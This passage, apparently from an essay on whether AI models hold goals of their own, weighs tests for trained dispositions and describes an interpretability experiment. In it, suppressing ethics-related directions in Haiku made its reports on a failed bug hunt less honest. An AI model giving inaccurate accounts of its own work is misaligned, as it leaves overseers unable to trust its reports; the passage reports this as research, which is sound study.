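These are sensible tests, but Shkolnikov also asks for evidence that an objective originated in the model independently of its training and context. People would fail that test too, since their aims come from genes, upbringing and circumstances. Shkolnikov also accepts that bacteria have biological objectives, although evolution supplied them. It seems better to ask whether an aim stays with a system when its situation changes. An aim that a model takes from a single prompt is like a script, while one that training left in its weights, and that guides it under many different prompts, is more like a value from someone's upbringing.

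Researchers can test for an aim of the latter kind by altering the model internally. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for words about ethics and reflection in Haiku, its reports on the failed bug hunt became less honest, even though the prompt didn't mention honesty. This is some evidence that a trained disposition was guiding its behavior. To test whether Haiku could also give up such a disposition, they would have to show it a case where the disposition did harm, let its response affect its weights, and check whether it kept the disposition when the supposed harm turned out to be a mistake.
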